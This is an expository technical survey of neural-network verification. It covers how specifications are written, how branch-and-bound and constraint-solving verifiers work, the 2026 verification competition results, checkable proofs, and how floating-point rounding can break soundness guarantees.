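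Even the two closest images of each digit are more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the 2021 edition of the main verification competition. Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of test images. This is partly because the distance measure is very sensitive to small shifts, but they also report large gaps with ordinary straight-line distance. Local robustness is still useful against someone who tampers slightly with a known image, but it offers little assurance about new images.

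Their alternative describes inputs by what happens inside the network. A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. For the digit 1, they list the units that are active on at least 99% of the training images of 1s (set A) and those that are active on at most 1% (set D). The two lists form an activation pattern, and the specification is:

for every x: if all units in A are active and all units in D are inactive, then f(x) = 1

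A verifier proved this over all possible images for a network with four layers of 256 units. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. The 84% figure is often quoted, but it applies only to the digit 1. Patterns found in the same way for the other digits cover between 71% and 82% of their test images.

The 99% setting is a compromise. At 100%, the pattern lists fewer units and 1,124 of the 1,135 test images follow it, but the verifier also finds misclassified images that follow it. At 95%, only 456 test images follow the pattern. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder. The researchers combined patterns with neighbourhoods of ε = 0.12 and could rule out one particular wrong label in 3 of 7 cases.

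Robust errors can still occur with this method. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is labeled 7 but follows the verified pattern for 1, so the proof guarantees that the network will classify it as a 1. They blame the label because the image also looks like a 1 to people. They may be right, but the proof can't show whether the label is wrong. The pattern comes from the network itself, so if the network had learned to rely on the wrong feature, the pattern would include the units that respond to that feature. The pattern is also specific to particular units, so an engineer who retrains the network has to extract a new one.

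### Global properties

Another way to cover new inputs is global robustness, which drops the reference input and quantifies over all inputs. The obvious version requires f(x) = f(x′) for any two inputs within ε of each other. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that this forces the network to give the same output for all inputs. For example, if ε is 1 mg, a classifier that checks doses must treat 10 mg like 11 mg, 11 mg like 12 mg, and so on up to 20,000 mg, so it must either flag both 10 mg and 20,000 mg or pass both.

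They describe several ways around this:

- Limit how much the scores may change, instead of the label. If dist(x, x′) ≤ δ, then no score may differ by more than ε. A prescription that scores 0.49 and a neighbour that scores 0.51 can still get different verdicts.
- Tie the limit to the distance, which is called Lipschitz continuity. No score may differ by more than K · dist(x, x′), for a fixed constant K. This has the same gap near the threshold.
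- Add a label ⊥ for "not robust here". Two inputs within δ of each other must get the same label unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The hospital's classifier would then need a band of abstention between the doses it passes and the doses it flags. A classifier that returns ⊥ for everything also satisfies the rule, so this specification needs a minimum answer rate.

Other global properties express knowledge about the task. Monotonicity could require that raising the dose, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the overdose score. A simple kind of fairness requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute i, such as sex, get the same verdict:

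for all x, x′: if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, then f(x) = f(x′)

Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple, because a designer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network. The remaining inputs may still reveal it.

These are all hyperproperties, meaning that they relate several runs of the network, so a single output cannot show a violation. To check them with an ordinary verifier, Boetius and Leue join copies of the network into one larger network, with a small network in front that generates the related inputs and another behind that compares the results. A specification with global properties also needs rules such as the dose rule, which state what some of the verdicts must be. Without them, a hospital classifier could give every prescription the same low score and still be robust, Lipschitz continuous, monotone and fair, while missing every overdose.

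### Images from a simulator

For camera images, a simulator can supply the missing definition. A simulator g turns a configuration s, which lists such things as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather, into an image g(s). Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the specification over configurations:

for every s: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Here Φ is the required relation between the configuration and the verdict, for example "if s contains a pedestrian ahead, the verdict is brake". The configuration includes the pedestrian's position, so nobody has to find the pedestrian in the pixels. The specification can also require a perception network p to recover the configuration to within a tolerance, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, and leave the driving decision to a separate component.

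A proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, including ones nobody has rendered, but no others. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If the simulator never produces images of white trucks against bright skies, the classifier can pass the proof and still fail in those conditions. The verifier also needs a mathematical description of the simulator, which is a large program. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a much smaller simulator as their example, a script that places white one-pixel obstacles on a black grid. The network must output "change direction" if any obstacle is in the bottom half.

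Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, got round the last difficulty by training a network G to act as the image generator. It takes a car's distance from a lane marker, d, and its angle to the marker, θ, and draws a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. A second network, P, estimates the distance from the image. The specification for each small range of distances and angles was:

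for every d and θ in the range: |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

The space was divided into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property in 218, found a counterexample in 56 and reached no conclusion in 126, after about 208 hours in total. The output here is a number, but the same method would work for a label such as "too close". Each counterexample comes with a distance and an angle, which are more informative to an engineer than an altered image would be.

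They proved correctness relative to G, which draws exactly one picture for each distance and angle, so the proof does not cover a real view with a shadow across the road. In another experiment, the researchers gave G an extra input that varied a break in the painted line. The verifier proved only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88, even with a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres and a redesigned P.

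### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues don't try to define a stop sign at all. They train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and use its verdict in the formula. The driving network f then has to satisfy:

for every x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

They call g a specification network. It could come from the developer, a public repository or a regulator. To avoid shared mistakes, they advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design.

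A proof guarantees that f brakes whenever g recognises a sign. If g misses a sign that is half covered in snow, f may accelerate without violating the specification. If g classifies a red advertisement as a stop sign, f has to brake for it. The property holds automatically if g never outputs "yes", so anyone who relies on the proof should check that g recognises real signs.

The experiments used very small networks. In one set, f had to output a given class whenever g detected that class. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. For German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, it proved the property for all the networks. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains this success. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the rules.

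A specification network can also exclude nonsense images, which otherwise make up many of the counterexamples to global properties. Here g is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It tends to reproduce familiar inputs more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the rule applies only where dist(x, g(x)) ≤ ε. A real but unusual image, such as a sign lit by blue emergency lights, may therefore fall outside the guarantee.

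### Does the formula mean what people meant?

Suppose the hospital proves that its classifier flags every prescription with dose(x) > 4000. A patient then receives two prescriptions for 3,000 mg a day each, and the classifier passes both. This conforms to the formula, but the pharmacists who asked for a limit of 4,000 mg a day meant the patient's total.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) separates conformance from fidelity. A system conforms if it satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, and standard tools can often decide whether it does. A reading is faithful if it means what the original words meant. No algorithm can decide fidelity, but a single example can refute it, as the two prescriptions do here.

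Such gaps are easy to create. Boetius and Leue describe monotonicity in words as requiring that an output not increase when a given input increases. As printed, their formula compares any two inputs where the second has the higher value, with no condition on the other inputs. Read literally, it lets the output depend only on that one input, so a network whose output depends on both dose and age would violate it.

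*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. The specification for a list-sorting program requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because it never requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

The tool claimcheck uses two language models to look for gaps between a request and its formal specification. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to read sorting into the formula. The second compares the translation with the request and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

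The test set had 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text, in four formal languages. Many were faulty because someone had deliberately changed one side. In 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, the formal text had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs caught. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. With a list of harmless rewrites and common errors in its instructions, it scored 83.0% to 88.9%, and claimcheck scored 87.9% to 93.1%.

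When the translating model could see the request, the share of faulty pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports the reason for hiding it. The benefit depends on the models, though. A stronger judge scored 91.4% to 94.8% in a single call, and a version of claimcheck added almost nothing once that judge had the list. Parts of the test were also easy, because most faulty pairs in two of the languages stated the opposite of the request. Amster and colleagues tested short program specifications and mathematical statements. These are more like the dose rule than like a specification network, whose million weights nobody can translate into a sentence to compare with "stop sign".

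Shashank instead looks for disagreement between two formal readings of each requirement. In the FCP system, two language models each write a reading without seeing the other's work or the system under test. A solver then searches for a behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, a person decides which reading is right. FCP also checks for rules that never apply and requirements that contradict each other.

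One test request, for an online checkout, required that shipping be free on baskets of $50 or more and that adding items never lower the amount charged. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50 basket costs $50, so no program can satisfy both rules. The hospital would make the same kind of mistake if it asked for both a cutoff at exactly 4,000 mg and the naive form of global robustness.

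The models wrote 98 formal readings for four hardware designs. All were well-formed, but only 44 matched the reference reading Shashank used. In 244 cases, a design broke a requirement. A simpler method, which accepts a requirement whenever a model's own formal properties are proved, would have approved 56 of these cases (23%), while FCP approved none. All 45 disagreements between the two models involved a real error. However, FCP needed more human review. On the correct reference designs, it accepted 31 of 104 readings without review, compared with 92 for the simpler method.

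Agreement was less reliable. In ten programming tasks, three models' programs passed their own tests but still broke the request in 33 instances. Relying on those tests meant approving all 33, while FCP approved 3, all in a task about gift cards. The request set a $500 cap on the balance and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more, but didn't make clear whether a program should count the bonus when checking a load against the cap. Under the reference reading, a program should accept a load of $495.01, even though the bonus then takes the balance over the cap. Both translating models and all three programming models counted the bonus. Another model in the system had flagged the phrase about the cap as ambiguous, so the cap rule was left for a person to resolve. But the answer also determines which loads a program must accept, and the separate rule about loads was not flagged. The two translations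 of that rule agreed, so FCP approved all three programs on it, although each of them broke it.

All the models were from the Claude family, and models from different developers might share fewer misreadings. As a remedy, Shashank had another model adopt the interpretation that the first two had not chosen. This removed the 3 false approvals but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. He designed the remedy after seeing the failure it was meant to fix.

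## Proving that a verdict holds for every input in a region

The regions verifiers check usually contain infinitely many inputs, such as every dose between 4,000 and 20,000 mg, so a verifier can't run the network on each one. Instead, it does arithmetic on whole ranges of inputs.

### How a verifier works

Most verifiers hunt for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose verdict breaks the rule. If the verifier can show that none exists, the rule holds. The search usually has four steps:

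1. Encode the problem. The verifier combines the region, the network's arithmetic and the negation of the rule. If the rule requires a positive score, the negation is that the score is 0 or less. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the negation is that at least one of the nine wrong digits scores as high as the right one.
2. Bound the output. The verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain every score the network can produce in the region. If the whole range satisfies the rule, nothing more is needed.
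3. Try some inputs. If the range is too wide to settle the matter, the verifier runs the network on promising inputs, such as those where the score looks lowest.
4. Split. If no counterexample turns up, the verifier divides the region and repeats the process on each piece, where the bounds are usually tighter.

The verifier returns "verified" once it has proved every piece, and "violated" as soon as it finds a counterexample. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or memory first, or if its bounds are too loose and it cannot split.

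Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

score = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The verdict is "accept" if the score is positive, and the rule requires that verdict for every x in the range. Each ReLU unit can output anything from 0 to 1. If the verifier treats the two units separately, it can only conclude that the score lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds allow negative scores, so they don't prove the rule. The verifier can't find a counterexample either, because none exists. A score of −0.5 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

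We now split the range at 0. When x lies between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. When x lies between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 instead, and the score is again at least 0.5. The two pieces cover the whole range, so the result is "verified".

The choice of split point affects how many splits the verifier needs. If it had split at 0.5, the lower bound on the piece from −1 to 0.5 would have been 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0. A lower bound of 0 doesn't prove that the score is positive, so the verifier would have had to split again.

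If we replace 1.5 by 0.8, the lower bound on each half is −0.2. This time the score reaches that bound, since x = 1 gives 0.8 − 1 − 0 = −0.2, so the verifier returns "violated" with the counterexample x = 1.

A verifier that never splits would return "unknown" for the original network even though the rule holds, so "unknown" is not evidence of a fault. The verdict can also leave out useful partial results. For example, a verifier might prove the hospital's rule for every dose above 4,500 mg but fail to prove it nearer the limit. Pharmacists could then check the doses between 4,000 and 4,500 mg themselves.

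### Tighter bounds

The two units in the example depend on the same x, which interval bounds ignore. Linear bound propagation takes it into account. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network, layer by layer. For x between −1 and 1, two such lines are:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2  and  ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, so the score in the example is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The verifier therefore proves the rule without splitting.

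Lines don't always suffice. For example, over the same range, the score 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is 0.2 when x is negative and 0.2 + x otherwise, so it never falls below 0.2. To find a lower bound, the verifier needs a line below ReLU(2x), which can be ax for any slope a between 0 and 2. The bound on the score is −0.8 with a = 0 and −0.3 with a = 0.5, which is the best slope. The verifier therefore has to split the range at 0, where both units change from inactive to active, and the bound on each half is then exactly 0.2.

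Researchers call this combination of splitting and bounding "branch and bound". According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it underlies the best current tools. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds and runs many of the calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

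A tool can split the input range, or it can split on a unit, which gives one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. Splitting inputs works well when a network has few inputs, but an image of a handwritten digit can have 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

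The competition gives some idea of how much splitting helps. One set of problems consists of 186 checks on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the rule holds in 139 of them. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the 139. Five tools that split proved them all. (The tools differ in other ways too, including the hardware their teams chose.)

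### Constraint solving

An older approach treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities. Its best-known example is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017. The name combines ReLU with "simplex", a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, describe the method as it works in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Applied to the network with the constant 1.5, it starts from these constraints, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of the two units and y is the score:

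−1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  0 ≤ f₁ ≤ 1,  0 ≤ f₂ ≤ 1,  y = 1.5 − f₁ − f₂,  y ≤ 0

The last constraint is the negated rule. The simplex algorithm can't handle ReLU directly, so the solver sets aside the conditions f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x) and looks for numbers that satisfy the rest. One solution is x = 0, f₁ = f₂ = 0.75 and y = 0. This is not a counterexample, because both units output 0 when x is 0.

The solver then splits on the ReLU unit f₁. If f₁ is active, x is at least 0 and f₁ = x. Then −x can't be positive, so f₂ = 0 and the solver doesn't need to split on that unit. The score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5 and contradicts y ≤ 0. The inactive case ends in a similar contradiction. No case is left, so the rule holds. Solvers report this result as "unsat", because nothing satisfies the negated rule, and report a counterexample as "sat".

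If the solver can't rule out splits in advance, the number of cases doubles with each unit. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units, which in principle allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Early verification of these networks took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

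### What NP-completeness implies

Isac and colleagues note that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the rule only sets upper and lower limits on inputs and outputs. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

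3-SAT is a classic hard problem: deciding whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network that starts from 1 and subtracts one such unit for each clause outputs 1 only if every clause is true. The specification also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, which a few more units can detect, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

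This describes the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools gave the right answer on every one.

A larger classifier is not necessarily harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those rules let only a single pixel change. It proved 123 of 200 rules for two vision transformers, which are a more complicated kind of image classifier but had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

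NP-completeness applies only to verifiers that must always reach a definite answer. Interval bounds take about as long to calculate as running the network a few times, but they often lead to "unknown". In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", so a user with a deadline may still get "unknown".

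### The 2026 competition

The competition runs every tool on the same problems, with a time limit for each. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 points for an incorrect result, and got nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set received 100.

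| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counter-examples | Total solved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
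| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The two leading tools solved 94% and 92% of the problems. Developers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The organisers found no errors in Vibecheck's results.

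The column of incorrect results counts both false "verified" verdicts and invalid counterexamples. A false "verified" is more dangerous because it could lead the hospital to rely on a classifier that misses overdoses, whereas anyone can expose an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so some of its 955 errors were probably invalid counterexamples rather than faulty networks it approved.

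The ranking also understates errors. A tool can't score below zero on a set of problems, so making many errors on one set may lower its total no more than making a few. NeuralSAT came fourth overall despite making 94 errors, 86 of them on a single set of text-classifier problems. Someone choosing a verifier for safety-critical work should look at the last column before the score.

### Correct answers without proofs

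The competition rewards correct answers, and a tool can give a correct answer without a proof. SobolBox runs the network on many inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If the outputs it finds all satisfy the rule, it may report "verified". The true range can be wider than the range it finds, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 such results. NNV and n2v also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

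The penalty discourages guessing only up to a point. With 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for an incorrect one, a guess pays off on average if the chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%. In practice the threshold is lower, since a false "verified" usually goes unpunished unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. (The organisers also have rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding decides the outcome.)

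On the vision transformer problems, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 rules held, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the problems' designers had removed most cases in which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also made 10 errors on other sets. The scores are not enough to tell whether ACT made a real advance on transformers or has a bug.

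One set of problems addresses this weakness. Its designers built networks with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, so they know some rules are false even if no tool can refute them. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this set, and NeuralSAT made 8 errors on it.

### Timeouts on robust image classifiers

Image classifiers trained specifically to make local robustness easier to prove can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a larger test, outside the competition's scoring, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to decide whether a classifier was robust around a given image. The test covered six classifiers, with 10,000 images for each. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and those alone took about 35 days of running time.

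The timeout rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between classifiers, which makes some of them hard to compare. Researchers usually rank such classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. On small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider version had 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all of those images were in fact robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would rank higher.

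The organisers selected 60 of these tasks for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

### Why "verified" is harder to check

A counterexample is a witness in Jülich's sense, because a separate checker can confirm it. To check x = 1 in the example with the constant 0.8, the checker only needs to run the network once and see that the score is −0.2. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the counterexample or whether the verifier's code has bugs.

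A "verified" verdict comes with no such evidence, so the user has to trust that the verifier covered every case without a mistake. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found bugs that made these tools approve false claims.

Such a bug can undermine a larger proof. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) designed a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They used Marabou to check that no single dose takes the patient's blood concentration above the safe limit. They then used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that, in a simplified model of the body, the concentration stays below the limit however long the treatment lasts. Rocq checks each step of the proof but accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. If Marabou were wrong,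 the conclusion could be false even though the Rocq proof contained no error.

Evidence for "verified" tends to be long, and there is a theoretical reason for this. A counterexample is always short because it is a single input. Isac and colleagues explain that a method for giving similarly short proofs whenever no counterexample exists would imply that two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Like NP-completeness, this result concerns the worst case, and many individual proofs are short.

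### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can record its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues (2022) added this feature to the verifier Marabou. The record is a tree that branches wherever the solver split the problem into cases, and each branch ends in a contradiction.

The evidence for a contradiction is a list of multipliers. In the example with the constant 1.5, the case where x is at least 0 has these two equations:

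y + f₁ + f₂ = 1.5
f₁ − x = 0

Multiplying the equations by 1 and −1 and adding the results gives y + f₂ + x = 1.5. In this case, y is at most 0, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at most 1 and can't equal 1.5. The checker needs only the multipliers 1 and −1 to confirm the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

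The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right network and rule, that each split covers both states of a ReLU unit, and that each deduction, such as f₂ = 0, follows from a permitted inference rule. It never has to search, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

The team tested this on 113 collision-avoidance checks that Marabou had reported as verified. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs had more than 1.46 million end points, and the checker rejected the multipliers at 77 of them. A slower but more precise solver then confirmed that all 77 cases were contradictory, so Marabou's answers were right even where its evidence was faulty. The proofs didn't cover the simplifications Marabou made to each problem before it started recording, and the team had switched off some features that couldn't yet produce evidence.

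Proof size is a bigger obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests on the same kind of network, in which proofs contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Marabou had 16 gigabytes of memory and ran out on 57 of 180 checks.

Much of that material is unnecessary, because a solver deduces many facts that it never uses. The 2025 method works backwards from each contradiction, marks the facts that the contradiction depends on and deletes the others. It can also drop a fact if the contradiction would hold without it. In the small example, the left side is at most 1, and the contradiction requires it to stay below 1.5. Without the deduction f₂ = 0, f₂ could be as large as 1 and the left side could reach 2, so the proof must keep that deduction. If the constant were 2.5, the contradiction would still hold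 and the proof could leave the deduction out.

On the collision-avoidance networks, this reduced the average proof by 82%, to about 53,000 lists, and cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. Deleting only the unused facts produced slightly larger proofs but eliminated memory failures, and Marabou completed 107 proofs instead of 82. Another 29 checks ran past the five-hour limit. The best competition tools, which don't have to produce proofs and can use graphics processors, solve very similar checks in under two minutes each.

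In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shortening proofs by using a simplified network. One part of the proof shows that the rule holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network allows for every output of the original. The rule must therefore hold for the original too. They describe this as work in progress.

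The checker could itself contain mistakes. Marabou's original checker is written in C++, which makes formal proofs about a program difficult. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which lets them prove properties of its code. The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs with their "verified" results, but its organisers have made this a long-term goal.

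## When the proven network is not the deployed one

A proof about a neural network usually concerns a function over the real numbers, where arithmetic is exact. The deployed network runs on a computer that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every step. Engineers may also have converted the model between file formats, which can change it slightly. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a proof can then apply to one object while the deployed system executes another. The two usually give almost the same scores, but near a threshold a tiny difference can flip the verdict.

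### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format, single precision, has 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but it can't store 16,777,217. Suppose a program adds from left to right in this format:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

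16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the program rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. In the second line, every result is a number it can store exactly. In double precision, the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. If this sum were the hospital classifier's score, and the classifier flagged scores of 0.5 or more, the verdict would depend on both the order of addition and the format.

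Rounding errors in trained networks are usually very small, so they matter only when a score is very close to the threshold. For example, in double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes out as 0.6. A classifier that flags scores above 0.6 would flag the first sum and pass the second.

The order in which a network's sums are added depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. The people who train the network rarely choose it. A processor that splits a long sum among parallel units may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same network can score the same input slightly differently on two runs.

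### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network over the real numbers. It is practically sound if whatever it proves is true of every output the deployed program can produce, given its number format, rounding and the orders in which it may add numbers.

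Many verifiers guard against rounding, but only in their own calculations. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range always contains the exact score. That range can still miss the score that the deployed program computes. For example, a verifier that computes the sum above in the second order never has to round, so its range contains only 1, while a program that uses the first order returns 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because 1 is the exact answer.

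Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds cover the deployed output if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier matches that order, along with the program's number format and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, the guarantee no longer holds. The verifier would then need to find the order that gives the most extreme result, and obvious guesses, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it. The researchers suspect that this search is NP-hard.

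They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on handwritten-digit classifiers that they had deliberately altered to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these classifiers got 98.11% of test images right in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Every configuration certified images on at least one network that misbehaves at a precision other than the verifier's own, so none was practically sound.

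This is evidence about what a malicious supplier could do, not about how often rounding overturns a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such cases in three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic had approved many of their verdicts as robust. For changes of the size researchers usually study, Murray found no certified test image that the deployed network classified differently once changed. Murray found failures only at distances of about two millionths or less.

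The result was different for versions with tampered weights. At the usual distances, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for colour photographs, and it may have missed others. The tampered digit classifier got 98.33% of test images right, compared with 98.40% for the original, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the tampering. Rounding is therefore less of a risk for a hospital that trains its own classifier than for one that downloads a classifier from an unknown source.

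Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, ideally a fixed order of operations that the verifier can copy. *TorchLean* addresses the related problem of conversions by using a single definition of what a network computes, written in the proof assistant Lean, both to run the network and to check results from verifiers. If a hospital runs the network with other software, the guarantee does not cover that software.

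### Borderline counterexamples in the competition

The organisers of the verification competition face the same problem when they check counterexamples. Their program also rounds, so a genuine counterexample can appear to narrowly fail the conditions. In earlier years they therefore accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes what counts as a violation. Suppose the rule requires a positive score, and the lowest score in the region is 0.00005. The rule holds, and one tool proves it, but another submits the lowest-scoring input as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a score of 0.00005 counts as "0 or less", so the organisers would have to accept both the proof and the counterexample, even though they contradict each other.

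Under the 2026 rule, the submitted input must lie inside the region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with fixed versions of the software:

- If the output breaks the rule exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "verified" lose points.
- If the output breaks the rule only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise anyone who answered "verified".

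Both tools in the example would still get full points, but a borderline counterexample would no longer count as evidence against a proof.

The organisers' run also involves rounding. If the true lowest score were a billionth above 0 and their program rounded it to 0, they would accept the counterexample and penalise a proof that is correct over the real numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the software makes such results reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation.

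### A certifier with proved code

False approvals can come from rounding or from bugs in the checking program. To address the bugs, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built a certifier small enough to prove correct, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. Murray later tried to refute this certifier's approvals.

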